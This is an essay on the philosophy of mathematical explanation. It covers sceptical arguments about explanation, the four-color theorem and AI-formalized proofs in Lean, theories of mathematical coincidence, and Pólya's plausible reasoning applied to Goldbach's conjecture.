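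But the distance to Paris is a plain fact once we say where we're measuring from. It could likewise be a plain fact whether a proof answers a given question. So this argument makes it harder to sort all proofs into two groups, but it doesn't show that nothing in mathematics gets explained.

### A different sense of the word

Mark Zelcer's attack in 2013 went further. According to D'Alessandro, Zelcer argued that mathematicians seldom talk about explanation, and that when they do, they don't mean what scientists mean. He listed four differences:

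- Scientific explanations are closely tied to prediction, and mathematics makes no predictions.
- Every natural fact presumably has an explanation, but some mathematical facts have none.
- Scientific explanations make things less surprising, but mathematical truths are necessary, so they can't be surprising.
- Understanding a scientific explanation gives us new scientific knowledge, and a mathematical explanation could not inform us in this way.

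Zelcer suggested that mathematicians who call a proof explanatory may only be praising its style, because it is clear, satisfying or useful in teaching.

Erik Weber and Joachim Frans replied that many theories of scientific explanation don't require any special link with prediction or surprise, and don't imply that everything has an explanation. Two of the differences also look doubtful. The argument about squares of primes yields predictions that we can test by counting. A necessary truth can surprise anyone who hasn't seen why it is necessary, as Kummer's convergence test surprised Pringsheim.

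D'Alessandro adds that Zelcer's conclusion wouldn't follow even if all four differences were real. Scientific and mathematical explanation could still be two kinds of explanation that share some features, such as producing understanding.

### How often mathematicians talk about explanation

Zelcer's other complaint is easier to test. Steiner wrote that mathematicians "routinely" distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only demonstrate, while Resnik and Kushner wrote that mathematicians "rarely" describe themselves as explaining. D'Alessandro's survey supports Steiner, citing hundreds of examples in the literature. But philosophers picked these examples because they were about explanation, so we can't use them to judge how common such talk is.

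Individual examples can also be less clear than they look. One of D'Alessandro's is a public collaboration in 2015 about polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. For each polynomial P that can't be factored, we take 1/(1 + P). The first three such polynomials are t + 1, t and t² + t + 1, which give

1/t + 1/(t + 1) + 1/(t² + t) = 0,

because the first two terms add up to 1/(t² + t), and anything added to itself is 0. Polynomials of higher degree contribute infinitely many more terms, and yet the whole sum seemed to come to 0 as well. The organizers proposed to find a "theoretical explanation". D'Alessandro says that they already knew the result was true, but the proposal he quotes says only that calculations appeared to show it. A sceptic could therefore say that "explanation" here just meant a first proof.

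To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues counted words in a large collection of papers. They found in 2019 that mathematicians use "explain" and related words less in their research papers than physicists do. This seems to favor the sceptics, but the counts are hard to interpret because mathematicians often use "explain" for saying what a term means or how to do a calculation, and they can ask for an explanation without using the word.

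D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, tried to get around this by having a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a random sample of 5,000 mathematics papers from an online archive. He gave it the papers 25 at a time, together with part of an encyclopedia article on mathematical explanation, and asked it to quote passages about why a result is true. At first it included many passages that only called something "nice" or "instructive", so he had it filter its own results and discard at least half.

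About 1,250 passages from 735 papers were left. He estimated that 20% of the passages were clearly about explanation, 60% were borderline and 20% showed little sign of it. If the papers divide in the same way, about 3% of the 5,000 contain a clear case and about 12% contain a clear or borderline one.

These figures are rough because they rest on one person's impression of the passages, and nobody measured how many the model missed. Many papers contributed more than one passage, so the share of papers with a clear case could also be somewhat above 3%. It would reach 5% only if each of the roughly 250 clear passages came from a different paper.

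D'Alessandro doesn't think this settles whether "routinely" or "rarely" is the better word, because that depends on how often we expect mathematicians to discuss explanation. Most of a research paper consists of calculations, known results and variations on standard arguments. Still, a few percent of papers is far from what most readers would call routine. Steiner could say that mathematicians draw the distinction more often when they talk or teach, but a study of papers can't confirm that.

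Talk of explanation also appears in many fields of mathematics. Combinatorics made up 6.2% of the papers with examples and 5.2% of the whole sample, while probability and statistics made up 2.3% and 3.0%. According to Gemini's own analysis, mathematicians in geometry, algebra and topology often look for a deeper structure behind several results, whereas in analysis "explanation" more often concerns why a particular method works or fails. If that is right, Zelcer has a point about the word, since it doesn't always refer to the same thing even within mathematics.

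### Whether they agree

If explanation were only a matter of taste, we would expect mathematicians to disagree about which proofs explain. Studies of their judgements have had mixed results. In 2016 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found wide disagreement about its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. But in a 2021 survey by Mejía-Ramos, Tanya Evans and colleagues, mathematicians who compared nine proofs largely agreed.

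The two results are compatible. The first study didn't include a separate question about explanation, and people agree more easily on which of two proofs is better than on how good a single proof is. The nine proofs were also all of the same theorem, so the survey provides little evidence about whether mathematicians would agree in other cases.

Agreement doesn't refute Zelcer, though. The mathematicians could all have been ranking the proofs by how clearly they were written. To answer him, we need a case where a proof is clear but doesn't explain its result, and D'Alessandro's collection contains one. In a 2001 paper, Bryant avoids a body of theory that would have taken a long time to introduce, and says that this hardly lengthens the proofs. But he also says that the proofs don't explain why anyone could have expected the results, which therefore seem "somewhat miraculous". So Bryant made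 the paper easier to read but less explanatory, which would make little sense if explaining were just good style.

### A difference in the proofs themselves

It would be a stronger answer to the sceptics if we could point to something in a proof that makes it explanatory. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, proposes that an explanation proves a general statement by an argument that works the same way for every case, and then applies it to the case in question. For example,

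12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444.

Ordinary multiplication proves that 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444, but doesn't explain why the answer consists only of 4s. We can explain this by writing 36 as 9 × 4. Since 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111, multiplying by 4 gives a row of 4s, just as multiplying by 7 would give a row of 7s. By contrast, Dowek sees nothing to explain in 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668.

But the second multiplication can be made to fit the definition too. We work out the product in the usual way, multiply both sides by an arbitrary number n, and then set n equal to 1. This proves a general statement and applies it to a particular case, but it explains nothing. The first example is different because its general statement accounts for the row of 4s, the feature that struck us. So Dowek's definition seems to need something like Lange's idea of a salient feature, which would make explanation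 depend on the audience again.

Dowek has a better answer to the worry that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of proof. He thinks a proof with two cases can still explain, and one with twelve perhaps explains less. There is no exact number of cases at which a proof stops explaining, just as there is no exact size at which things stop being microscopic, yet a whale is not microscopic. His example of a proof far past any plausible cutoff is the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem.

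### Why four colors are enough

The proof starts with the assumption that some map needs five colors. We take such a map with as few regions as possible, so any map with fewer regions can be colored with four. We can assume that no more than three regions meet at any point, and Euler's formula then implies that some region has at most five neighbors.

If a region has three neighbors or fewer, we merge it with one of them, color the smaller map with four colors, and then put the region back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for it. This contradicts our assumption that the map needs five colors, so the map can't contain such a region.

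Suppose instead that the region has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. We start from the red neighbor and collect every region we can reach by passing only through red and green ones. If the green neighbor isn't among them, we can exchange red and green in all of them. The red neighbor becomes green, which frees red for the middle region. If the green neighbor is among them, a chain of red and green regions closes a ring through the middle region that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. No chain of blue and yellow regions can cross this ring, so we can exchange blue and yellow on the blue neighbor's side of it, which frees blue.

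That leaves regions with five neighbors. Kempe thought he could deal with them by making two exchanges at once, but Heawood showed that the exchanges can interfere with each other. Appel and Haken, working with John Koch, therefore looked at larger groups of neighboring regions. They found a list of groups, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map needing five colors. A computer then checked that such a map could not contain any of these groups. Dowek gives the number of groups as 1,482, and Baker, whom D'Alessandro quotes, as 1,476.

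Dowek thinks this long check needs an explanation more than it provides one. If we drew 1,482 triangles and found that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides met at a single point in every one, we would want to know why.

Seymour asked in 2016 what about planes makes four colors enough. By then, nobody seriously doubted the theorem. He and three colleagues had published a proof in 1997 with only 633 groups, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had completed a version in which a computer checked every logical step. According to D'Alessandro, Seymour still found the proof unsatisfying because it relied so heavily on a computer, and he thought such a simple statement must have a better proof.

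A sceptic could reply that the proof partly answers Seymour's question, because it uses the facts that some region has at most five neighbors and that two chains can't cross without sharing a region, and both depend on the map being flat. That is fair, but the proof doesn't give a common reason why these two facts are enough in all 633 (or 1,482) groups. Seymour didn't learn what he wanted to know by shortening the proof or having it checked, so his dissatisfaction can't have been only about certainty, although it may have been partly about length.

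### Proofs with millions of lines

In 2026 people could ask the same question about much longer proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of copies of the AI system Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says this took 11 days and about 13 million lines. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's paper, counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Anthropic's staff sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

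Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to write a more modern proof in Lean, ran the code and confirmed that it passes. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated Anthropic but wrote that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and as far as he could tell, the new version faithfully follows the early literature. He was much more excited about what it meant for checking other mathematics.

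Buzzard also said his own project still had work to do. He had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's code is not yet in a form the library would accept. Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand, and it published a written guide alongside the code.

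This is good evidence that checking a proof differs from understanding it. It is weaker evidence that some proofs explain and others don't, because Buzzard asked for a readable document and a better library, not for the reason the theorem is true. The 13 million lines also follow essentially the same argument as the human proof. If that argument explains the theorem, externalists and internalists will disagree about whether the lines explain it too, just as they disagree about the imaginary billion-line proof.

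The second example is a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, which are the finite groups that don't break down any further. They are the groups with a prime number of elements, certain groups of permutations, sixteen more infinite families, and 26 groups that belong to no family. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) by Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Axiom directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

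Here the check did teach mathematicians something. Most of the mistakes it exposed in the published work were small, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to prove it another way. Like Kempe's readers, anyone who thought the published argument showed why the theorem holds was at least partly mistaken.

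Mathematicians had wanted a more accessible proof long before anyone checked it by computer. Scientific American describes a 350-page overview by Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon. Thomas (2015) reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that a group of mathematicians was partway through rewriting the whole proof. A computer check can show them which steps they can rely on, but they still have to make the proof accessible themselves.

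Computer-checked proofs may soon be common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them included some Lean code. Readers can now have good reason to believe a theorem long before any of them studies its proof. If mathematicians wanted only certainty from a proof, they would have little reason to study it after it had been checked.

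A sceptic can accept this and still deny that explanation is one definite thing. Axiom writes that the classification must explain why every finite simple group is forced onto the list. Here "explain" seems to mean little more than "prove", because the theorem has to establish that nothing is missing. Someone who asks why there are 26 exceptions, and not 20 or 30, wants something else, a reason for that number. Going through the cases shows that there are 26, but it needn't reveal a reason, and there may not be one.

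## Mathematical coincidence: truth without a unifying reason

If there is no reason why exactly 26 finite simple groups belong to no family, we might call the number a coincidence. But we normally use that word for things that could easily have gone differently, such as two friends meeting at an airport. A mathematical fact, such as 17 being prime, could not have been different. The philosopher Michael Potter argued in 1993 that no mathematical sentence is true by accident, since not even God would be free to make it false. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, agrees that nothing in mathematics is accidental in that sense, but thinks some truths are accidental in another.

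Mathematicians do talk about coincidences. Three of the usual examples are:

- The block 1828 occurs twice in the first ten digits of e, the base of natural logarithms, which begins 2.718281828.
- The fraction 355/113 agrees with π to six decimal places.
- The 13th digit of π and the 13th digit of e are both 9.

### Surprise and improbability

A coincidence can't be defined as a surprising truth, because a truth with a good reason can also surprise people, and some coincidences surprise nobody. For example, π and e first agree at their 13th digit. Unrelated digits agree about one time in ten, so a match by then is unsurprising, yet Lange reports that mathematicians widely regard it as a coincidence. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, adds that surprise depends on what a person expects and already knows, and we don't want that to decide whether two facts are connected.

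In *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?*, Lange (2010) also rejects the idea that a coincidence is a misleading combination of facts, because some coincidences mislead nobody and facts can be misleading in combination without being coincidental.

Improbability also fails to define mathematical coincidence. Timothy Gowers, whom Lange quotes, puts the chance that random digits would repeat a block of four as early as e does at one in several thousand. But the digits of e follow from its definition, so in the ordinary sense the chance of the repetition is 1. Someone who hasn't worked out the digits can be unsure about them, but then whether the repetition is a coincidence would again depend on what that person knew. It would also depend on which patterns people look for. For example, the six digits after the repetition are 459045, and 45, 90 and 45 are the angles of a right-angled triangle with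 two equal sides.

### Sixteen divisions or one proof

A calculator number is a six-digit number typed by going along a line of three digits on the keypad and back, such as 123321. An unsigned note in the *Mathematical Gazette* of December 1986 drew attention to these numbers. Is it a coincidence that 37 divides all sixteen of them?

We can prove that 37 divides all sixteen calculator numbers by doing each division. For example, 123321 is 37 × 3,333, and 951159 is 37 × 25,707. Each division shows that 37 divides one number but gives us no reason to expect that it divides the next, so the result still looks like luck even after we have proved it.

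"No Coincidence", a 1987 reply in the *Gazette*, gave the short proof, which covers all sixteen numbers at once. It uses the equal steps between the digits, which all the numbers share because of how we made them.

The proof also shows that the keypad hardly matters. The digits 1, 3 and 5 don't lie on a line, but they go up in equal steps, and 135531 is 37 × 3,663. If the three digits are a, b and c, the six-digit number leaves the same remainder on division by 37 as 10 × (2b − a − c). Since 2b − a − c is between −18 and 18, 37 divides the number exactly when 2b − a − c is 0, that is, when the steps are equal. For example, 124421 has unequal steps and leaves a remainder of 27. The result therefore depends on the equal steps, as Steiner would want.

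### Baker's mathematical accidents

Baker starts from David Owens's theory of ordinary coincidences. Suppose someone prays for rain and it rains. An atheist will call this a coincidence, meaning that the prayer and the rain had separate, unrelated causes. In mathematics, Baker suggests, separate proofs take the place of separate causes. To check that 355/113 matches π to six decimal places, we have to calculate π and divide 355 by 113, and neither calculation uses any part of the other.

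Baker then extends the idea to general statements. No solid sphere of gold is a mile wide, and neither is any solid sphere of enriched uranium. The laws of physics guarantee the statement about uranium, because such a sphere would explode long before it reached that size, but the one about gold just happens to be true. Baker thinks some mathematical truths are more like the one about gold. He proposes that a true general statement is accidental if it lacks a unified, non-disjunctive proof. He means this only as a sufficient condition, because a proof can fail to explain for reasons other than having many cases.

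The truth of two theorems can be a coincidence even though both follow from the same axioms, because the axioms can be too remote from the theorems to connect them. Baker compares this to the Big Bang, which is a cause of both the prayer and the rain but is too remote to connect them.

On this view, being accidental is a matter of degree. The more cases the best possible proof has to treat separately, the more accidental the theorem. Baker thinks our best evidence suggests that the four-color theorem is accidental, because the proof by Appel and Haken has well over a thousand cases. The later proof with 633 cases showed that Baker's figure was too high, but it didn't make the theorem any less accidental, since the best possible proof was the same all along.

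His other example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In 2009 nobody had proved it, though most number theorists believed it. The conjecture comes closest to failing for the smallest even numbers. Each even number around 100,000 is the sum of two primes in at least 500 ways, but 4, 6 and 8 have only one way each (2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 3 + 5). Baker's first thought was that the conjecture holds in its early cases by pure luck.

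Near misses alone don't make a truth accidental, however. Every even number is also the sum of two odd numbers, and here too the first cases have only one way each, 1 + 1 and 1 + 3. Nobody thinks this is lucky, because any even number n is (n − 1) + 1. So whether Goldbach's conjecture is accidental depends on what kind of proof it has. Assuming it is true, Baker describes three possibilities:

- **No proof.** The standard axioms might neither prove nor refute the conjecture. (It would then have to be true, because anyone could refute a false one by checking a single counterexample.) With no proof at all, it has no unified proof, so it is accidental.
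- **A unified proof.** There might be an elegant proof that nobody has found yet. Then the conjecture is not accidental.
- **A mixed proof.** A unified argument might cover all even numbers above some large N, while we could verify the smaller ones only one by one. Baker counts the conjecture as accidental here too, because even its best proof has a great many cases.

The third verdict seems too strong. The conjecture would hold for all the numbers above N for a common reason, and luck would play a part only for the finitely many others. It would be more natural to call the conjecture partly accidental.

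The first possibility raises another problem, because what we can prove depends on our axioms. Goodstein's theorem, a statement about whole numbers, has no proof in the usual first-order axioms of arithmetic but does have one in set theory. Baker suggests that the same truth could be accidental in one theory and explicable in another. But then we could add Goldbach's conjecture to the axioms, and it would have a one-line proof with no cases. Baker accepts that axioms are never accidental on his definition, so he needs an independent standard for choosing them. He suggests preferring axioms that give explanatory proofs of many important results, alongside virtues such as simplicity. That would rule out adding Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom, but to apply the standard we must already be able to recognize an explanatory proof.

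In practice, we can seldom show that a mathematical truth is accidental. Baker admits that we usually can't rule out that someone will later find a unified proof. If we fix the axioms and rules, a computer could in principle check every proof up to a certain length and establish that there is no short one. But a unified proof can be long, and nobody has a mechanical test for whether a proof is unified.

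### A shared premise is not a shared reason

Baker notices that the repeated block in e doesn't quite fit his analysis. We can't calculate the second 1828 without first calculating the digits before it, so the two occurrences don't have separate proofs. The single sum 1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/12! begins 2.718281828, which contains both. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and 0! is 1.

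Lange's account deals with this better. In his 2010 paper, he argues that the parts of a coincidence may have a common explainer but never have a common explanation. An explainer is a fact used to explain something, such as the infinite sum for e. The sum helps explain each block of digits, but nothing in it treats the two blocks alike or gives a reason for them to match. It also doesn't involve base ten, and the repetition disappears in base eight, where e begins 2.557605213.

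Ordinary coincidences can have this structure too. De Rizzo imagines a child who throws a wooden airplane so hard that it splits in two. The halves land on pianos on two different balconies, and each strikes a high A. The same throw caused both notes, but their match is still a coincidence. By contrast, if we fire a bullet horizontally and drop its empty case from the same height at the same moment, they land together (ignoring air resistance), and this is not a coincidence. Gravity accelerates both downwards at the same rate, so a single law explains why they land together.

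Lange's most recent definition adds the condition that a mathematical coincidence must stand out for identifying a natural property shared by all the cases it covers. There must also be no proof that treats all the cases together and in the same way, and derives the shared property from some other respect in which they are alike. The fact that 31 is prime and the seventh digit of π is 2 is therefore not a coincidence for Lange, because nothing about the combination stands out. De Rizzo allows boring coincidences, such as washing one's hands at the same moment as the Queen walks her dogs. Lange's usage seems closer to that of mathematicians, but the difference matters little, since both agree that a coincidence lacks a unifying reason.

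A common reason can also connect separate theorems. The mathematician Terry Gannon, whom Lange quotes, kept running into the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 while writing a doctoral thesis. They are the only whole numbers n for which the cosine of 360°/n is rational, and they also appeared in a result about theta functions, which are a kind of infinite series. Gannon found that they are exactly the numbers n for which at most two of the whole numbers from 1 to n share no factor greater than 1 with n. For 6, these are 1 and 5, while 5 is excluded because it has four. Lange thinks this explains the pattern only if the proofs of both theorems use this property directly. A proof that used it to list the five numbers and then checked them one at a time would leave the pattern unexplained.

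### What counts as a natural property

Both Lange and De Rizzo need the word "natural". Without it, we could say that all sixteen calculator numbers share the property of being 123321 or 321123 or one of the other fourteen, and no case-by-case proof would show a coincidence.

According to Baker, David Corfield built an account of accidental truths on this point. He calls a number cubeprime if it is a prime or a perfect cube, and observes that writing thirteen in any base and reversing the digits gives a cubeprime number.

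| Base | Thirteen | Reversed | Value | Prime or cube? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1101 | 1011 | 11 | prime |
| 3 | 111 | 111 | 13 | prime |
| 4 | 31 | 13 | 7 | prime |
| 5 | 23 | 32 | 17 | prime |
| 6 | 21 | 12 | 8 | cube |
| 7 | 16 | 61 | 43 | prime |
| 8 | 15 | 51 | 41 | prime |
| 9 | 14 | 41 | 37 | prime |
| 10 | 13 | 31 | 31 | prime |
| 11 | 12 | 21 | 23 | prime |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | 13 | prime |
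| 13 | 10 | 01 | 1 | cube |

From base 14 on, thirteen is a single digit, so reversing it changes nothing. The statement is therefore true, but only because "cubeprime" combines two unrelated kinds of number. Corfield considers a truth accidental when it uses concepts like this one, which don't pick out a natural kind.

Baker objects that it is no easier to say what makes a mathematical kind natural than to say what makes a truth accidental. He adds that Goldbach's conjecture may be accidental even though "even" and "prime" are natural concepts. He therefore reverses the order of explanation and proposes that a concept is unnatural if it appears only in accidental truths.

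If a unified proof has to rely on a natural property, as Lange holds, then it is circular to define natural properties as those that appear in truths with unified proofs. De Rizzo avoids the circle by taking natural concepts for granted and limiting the principles that can connect facts. A principle must not be so general that it would connect any two facts, like the principle that two facts both hold because each of them does, or so specific that it applies only to the case in question. De Rizzo doubts that unification can be defined completely, and these limits still leave room for judgement, though few people will hesitate over "cubeprime".

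### Coincidence as advice

*Indeterminacy, coincidence, and “Sourcing Newness” in mathematical research* (2022) starts from what mathematicians use the word "coincidence" to do. When they call two facts a coincidence, they are roughly suggesting that it isn't worth looking for a connection, and when they say "That's no coincidence!" they are suggesting that it is.

One of its examples is an operation that the Indian mathematician D. R. Kaprekar studied. We take a four-digit number whose digits are not all the same, arrange the digits in decreasing order, and subtract the number with the same digits in increasing order. Then we repeat this with the result. Starting from 3524, we get

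5432 − 2345 = 3087

8730 − 0378 = 8352

8532 − 2358 = 6174

and from then on we keep getting 6174. Every other starting number leads there too.

This looks worth investigating. If the digits in decreasing order are a, b, c and d, the first subtraction gives 999(a − d) + 90(b − c), which has only 54 possible values. So we can check 54 numbers instead of 8,991, and the result is less accidental on Baker's measure than it seemed. But we still have to follow the 54 numbers one by one, and the same procedure doesn't take all two-digit numbers to a single value, or all five-digit numbers. At some point most mathematicians will decide to stop investigating, and they can say so by calling the result a coincidence.

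This would be wrong as a definition, however. It is no coincidence that 37 divides the calculator numbers, yet there is little more to find out now that we have the short proof. The 2022 paper anticipates such objections by saying that its view is primarily about what people do with the word "coincidence", not a theory of which facts are coincidences. Lange wants the theory as well. He holds that a theorem's being no coincidence is as much a fact about mathematics as the theorem's truth.

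The advice can also be bad. The number theorist Richard Guy called early coincidences between small numbers the enemy of mathematical discovery, because they lead people to try to prove false statements. And people can dismiss a coincidence too soon, as happened with the most famous example.

### Monstrous moonshine

The j-function comes from the theory of elliptic curves. We can write it as an infinite series that begins

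1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + …

The Monster is the largest of the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Like any group, it can act as symmetries of a space. Its irreducible representations are the basic ways of doing this, and we can build all the others from them. The three smallest have dimensions 1, 196,883 and 21,296,876.

John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 1 + 196,883. According to Baker, many mathematicians at first thought this was purely a coincidence, since the two theories seemed to have almost nothing to do with each other. But the next coefficient fits too:

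21,493,760 = 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876.

Mathematicians soon realized that all the later coefficients are also sums of the Monster's dimensions. Every positive whole number is such a sum, since one of the dimensions is 1, but the first sums are striking because they need so few terms.

Mathematicians looked for a connection, and Richard Borcherds found one, for which he received a Fields Medal in 1998. It leads from the j-function to a 24-dimensional lattice, and from there to a string theory in 26-dimensional space-time, whose algebra has the Monster as its symmetry group. Baker says that if McKay's equation had been a coincidence, we could have proved it only by deriving 196,884 separately in each theory. Borcherds's work connects the two derivations, so the equation is not a coincidence.

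Baker thinks mathematicians are more willing to accept coincidences within one theory than between two. He mentions a correspondence between certain differential equations and models from physics. Nobody had adequately explained it by 2009, but researchers still believed it had an explanation.

### A fact or a gap in our knowledge

Perhaps every coincidence is a connection we have missed. Maarefi (2025), in *Lange on Mathematical Explanation*, says that the lack of a common explanation shows only that we have not yet found what the fact depends on. His example is the primes, which seem to occur at random. Yet the number of primes up to x is close to x divided by its natural logarithm, and the ratio approaches 1 as x grows. Gauss and Legendre guessed a rule of this kind from tables, and mathematicians proved it in 1896.

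Lange replies that Maarefi is talking about two different facts. We can explain why the count of primes grows as it does, but the exact sequence of primes and other numbers has no more striking a pattern than before. Explaining the growth doesn't show that there was a hidden reason for the sequence.

Moonshine also counts against defining a mathematical coincidence as a fact with no known reason. By that definition, McKay's equation was a coincidence until Borcherds explained it. But mathematicians say it turned out not to be a coincidence, which implies that it never was one and that anyone who called it one before he explained it was mistaken.

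So to call something a coincidence is to claim that no common reason exists, and usually our main evidence is that we haven't found one. We can get better evidence by checking whether the pattern continues. The Monster's dimensions kept turning up in later coefficients, and the rule for calculator numbers extends to digits that aren't in line on the keypad. But the block 1828 doesn't occur a third time in a row, and the repetition disappears in base eight. None of this is proof, since a real connection could produce only one visible match.

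It is much easier to show that something is not a coincidence, because one good proof is enough. This may be why several popular textbooks, according to the 2022 paper, use this kind of language only to say that something is "no coincidence" or "no accident".

In *Ground and Explanation in Mathematics* (2019), Lange uses coincidences to argue against externalist accounts. Every mathematical fact presumably depends on something, so if showing what it depends on were enough to explain it, even the matching digits of π and e would have an explanation. Maarefi accepts this, but thinks the explanation is minimal and not fruitful enough for mathematicians to care about. An externalist could instead say that we have explained why each digit is 9 without explaining why they match. But two facts that each depend on something also jointly depend on something, so the externalist would have to say that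 explaining the match requires both digits to depend on the same thing in the same way. This is very close to what Lange means by a common explanation.

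## Pólya's plausible reasoning and its record

Mathematicians often decide that a statement is probably true long before anyone proves it. The mathematician George Pólya studied how they do this in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, his two-volume book of 1954. What he called plausible reasoning makes a conjecture more or less credible but, unlike a proof, doesn't settle it, so later evidence can reverse the judgment. He thought such reasoning still follows patterns we can write down.

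Suppose that a conjecture A implies some consequence B. If B turns out to be false, so is A. If B turns out to be true, A might still be false, but most people will trust it more. Two of Pólya's patterns are about how much more, and a third is about analogy:

- **Improbable consequence.** A implies B, B was very improbable in itself, and B is true. Then A becomes very much more credible.
- **Probable consequence.** A implies B, B was quite probable anyway, and B is true. Then A becomes just a little more credible.
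- **Analogy.** A is analogous to B, and B is true. Then A becomes more credible.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives the first two from Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise a probability when we get new evidence. B can be true in two ways. Either A is true and B comes with it, or A is false and B just happens to be true. The new probability of A is the first possibility's share of the total:

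P(A | B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)]

Here P(B | not A) is the chance that B is true if A is false, which is what "probable in itself" has to mean. Suppose P(A) starts at 0.5. If B had a 1% chance without A, learning that B is true raises P(A) to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 0.99. If B had a 90% chance without A, P(A) rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53.

Pólya tentatively suggested that analogous statements A and B might both follow from some more general statement H. Suppose that H has a 30% chance of being true, and that if it is false, A and B are independent and each has a 50% chance. A then starts at 65%. Learning that B is true raises H to about 46% and A to about 73%. If a third analogous statement that H also implies then turned out to be false, H would be refuted and A would fall to 50%.

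Pólya declined to attach numbers like these. He held that a pattern determines only whether our confidence should rise or fall. The size of the change depends on what else a person knows, and two competent mathematicians can disagree about how much it should be without either making a mistake. Gowers calls the reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians mostly work with vaguer notions such as "extremely likely".

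### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

Computers have confirmed that every even number from 4 up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. Any single check fits Pólya's second pattern. For example, there are 664,579 primes below ten million, so two of them would very probably add up to ten million even if Goldbach's conjecture failed for some other number. Together, the checks rule out a small counterexample, but the smallest counterexample to a conjecture in number theory is sometimes enormous.

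In a 2007 paper that Gowers discusses, Baker argued that such checks do not, and should not, raise our confidence much. However many numbers we check, almost all numbers are larger, so the checked ones are minuscule and may not be typical. Gowers answers that this depends on the problem. If the largest possible value of some simple quantity in a network of n points were n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might well be convinced that it is always n − 1, because a more complicated pattern would almost certainly have appeared by then. He agrees that we should be more cautious about prime numbers.

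Baker also pointed out that mathematicians have better evidence. In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table showing how many ways each even number up to 1,000 can be written as a sum of two primes. The counts go up and down, but the trend is upwards, from 6 ways for 100 to 28 for 1,000. So small numbers really are untypical, but they are the ones where the conjecture is most likely to fail.

Gowers thinks the best evidence is that we can predict these counts. Near a large number n, about one number in every ln n (the natural logarithm of n) is prime. We can model the primes by discarding the multiples of small primes and keeping each remaining number at random, with a probability that gives the right total. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p is not a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, then n − p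 avoids being a multiple of 3 only when p leaves a remainder of 2, as about half of primes do. So multiples of 3 should split in about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. For example, 96 and 102 split in 7 and 8 ways, while 98 and 104 split in 3 and 5.

In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula that takes all the small primes into account in this way.

| Even number | Ways to split it | Prediction |
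|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 810 | about 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,402 | about 5,420 |
| 10,000,000 | 38,807 | about 38,790 |

This is Pólya's first pattern, since such close agreement would be very unlikely if the primes did not behave roughly as the model assumes. The model also predicts other things, such as how many pairs of primes differ by 2, so it has had many more chances to fail than Goldbach's conjecture alone would give it. If the model is right, the chance that an even number is not the sum of two primes shrinks so quickly as the numbers grow that the total over all unchecked even numbers is tiny. For the conjecture to fail at some huge even n, n − p would have to be non-prime for every prime p below n, which Gowers compares to a conspiracy.

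### Whether a fixed fact can have a probability

In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. Goldbach's conjecture therefore has probability 1 if it follows from the axioms and 0 if it is false, so the theory doesn't allow us to start from 0.5 and raise the probability as evidence accumulates.

Gowers compares this to a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. It is already heads or tails, but we can still reasonably say that the chance of heads is ½. He then takes an example from arithmetic. He adds the five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ that start at the 201st to 1,000,000, and asks whether the result is prime. Nothing here is random, but about 7% of the numbers in that range are prime, and the recipe seems to have nothing to do with being prime. So 7% is a sensible estimate until we do the calculation. (The number is 1,006,441,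 which turns out to be prime.)

The estimate is about a whole class of similar recipes, and Gowers extends this idea to conjectures. For him, calling Goldbach's conjecture almost certainly true means that its failure would require a kind of miracle that seldom has an explanation. This relies on his principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

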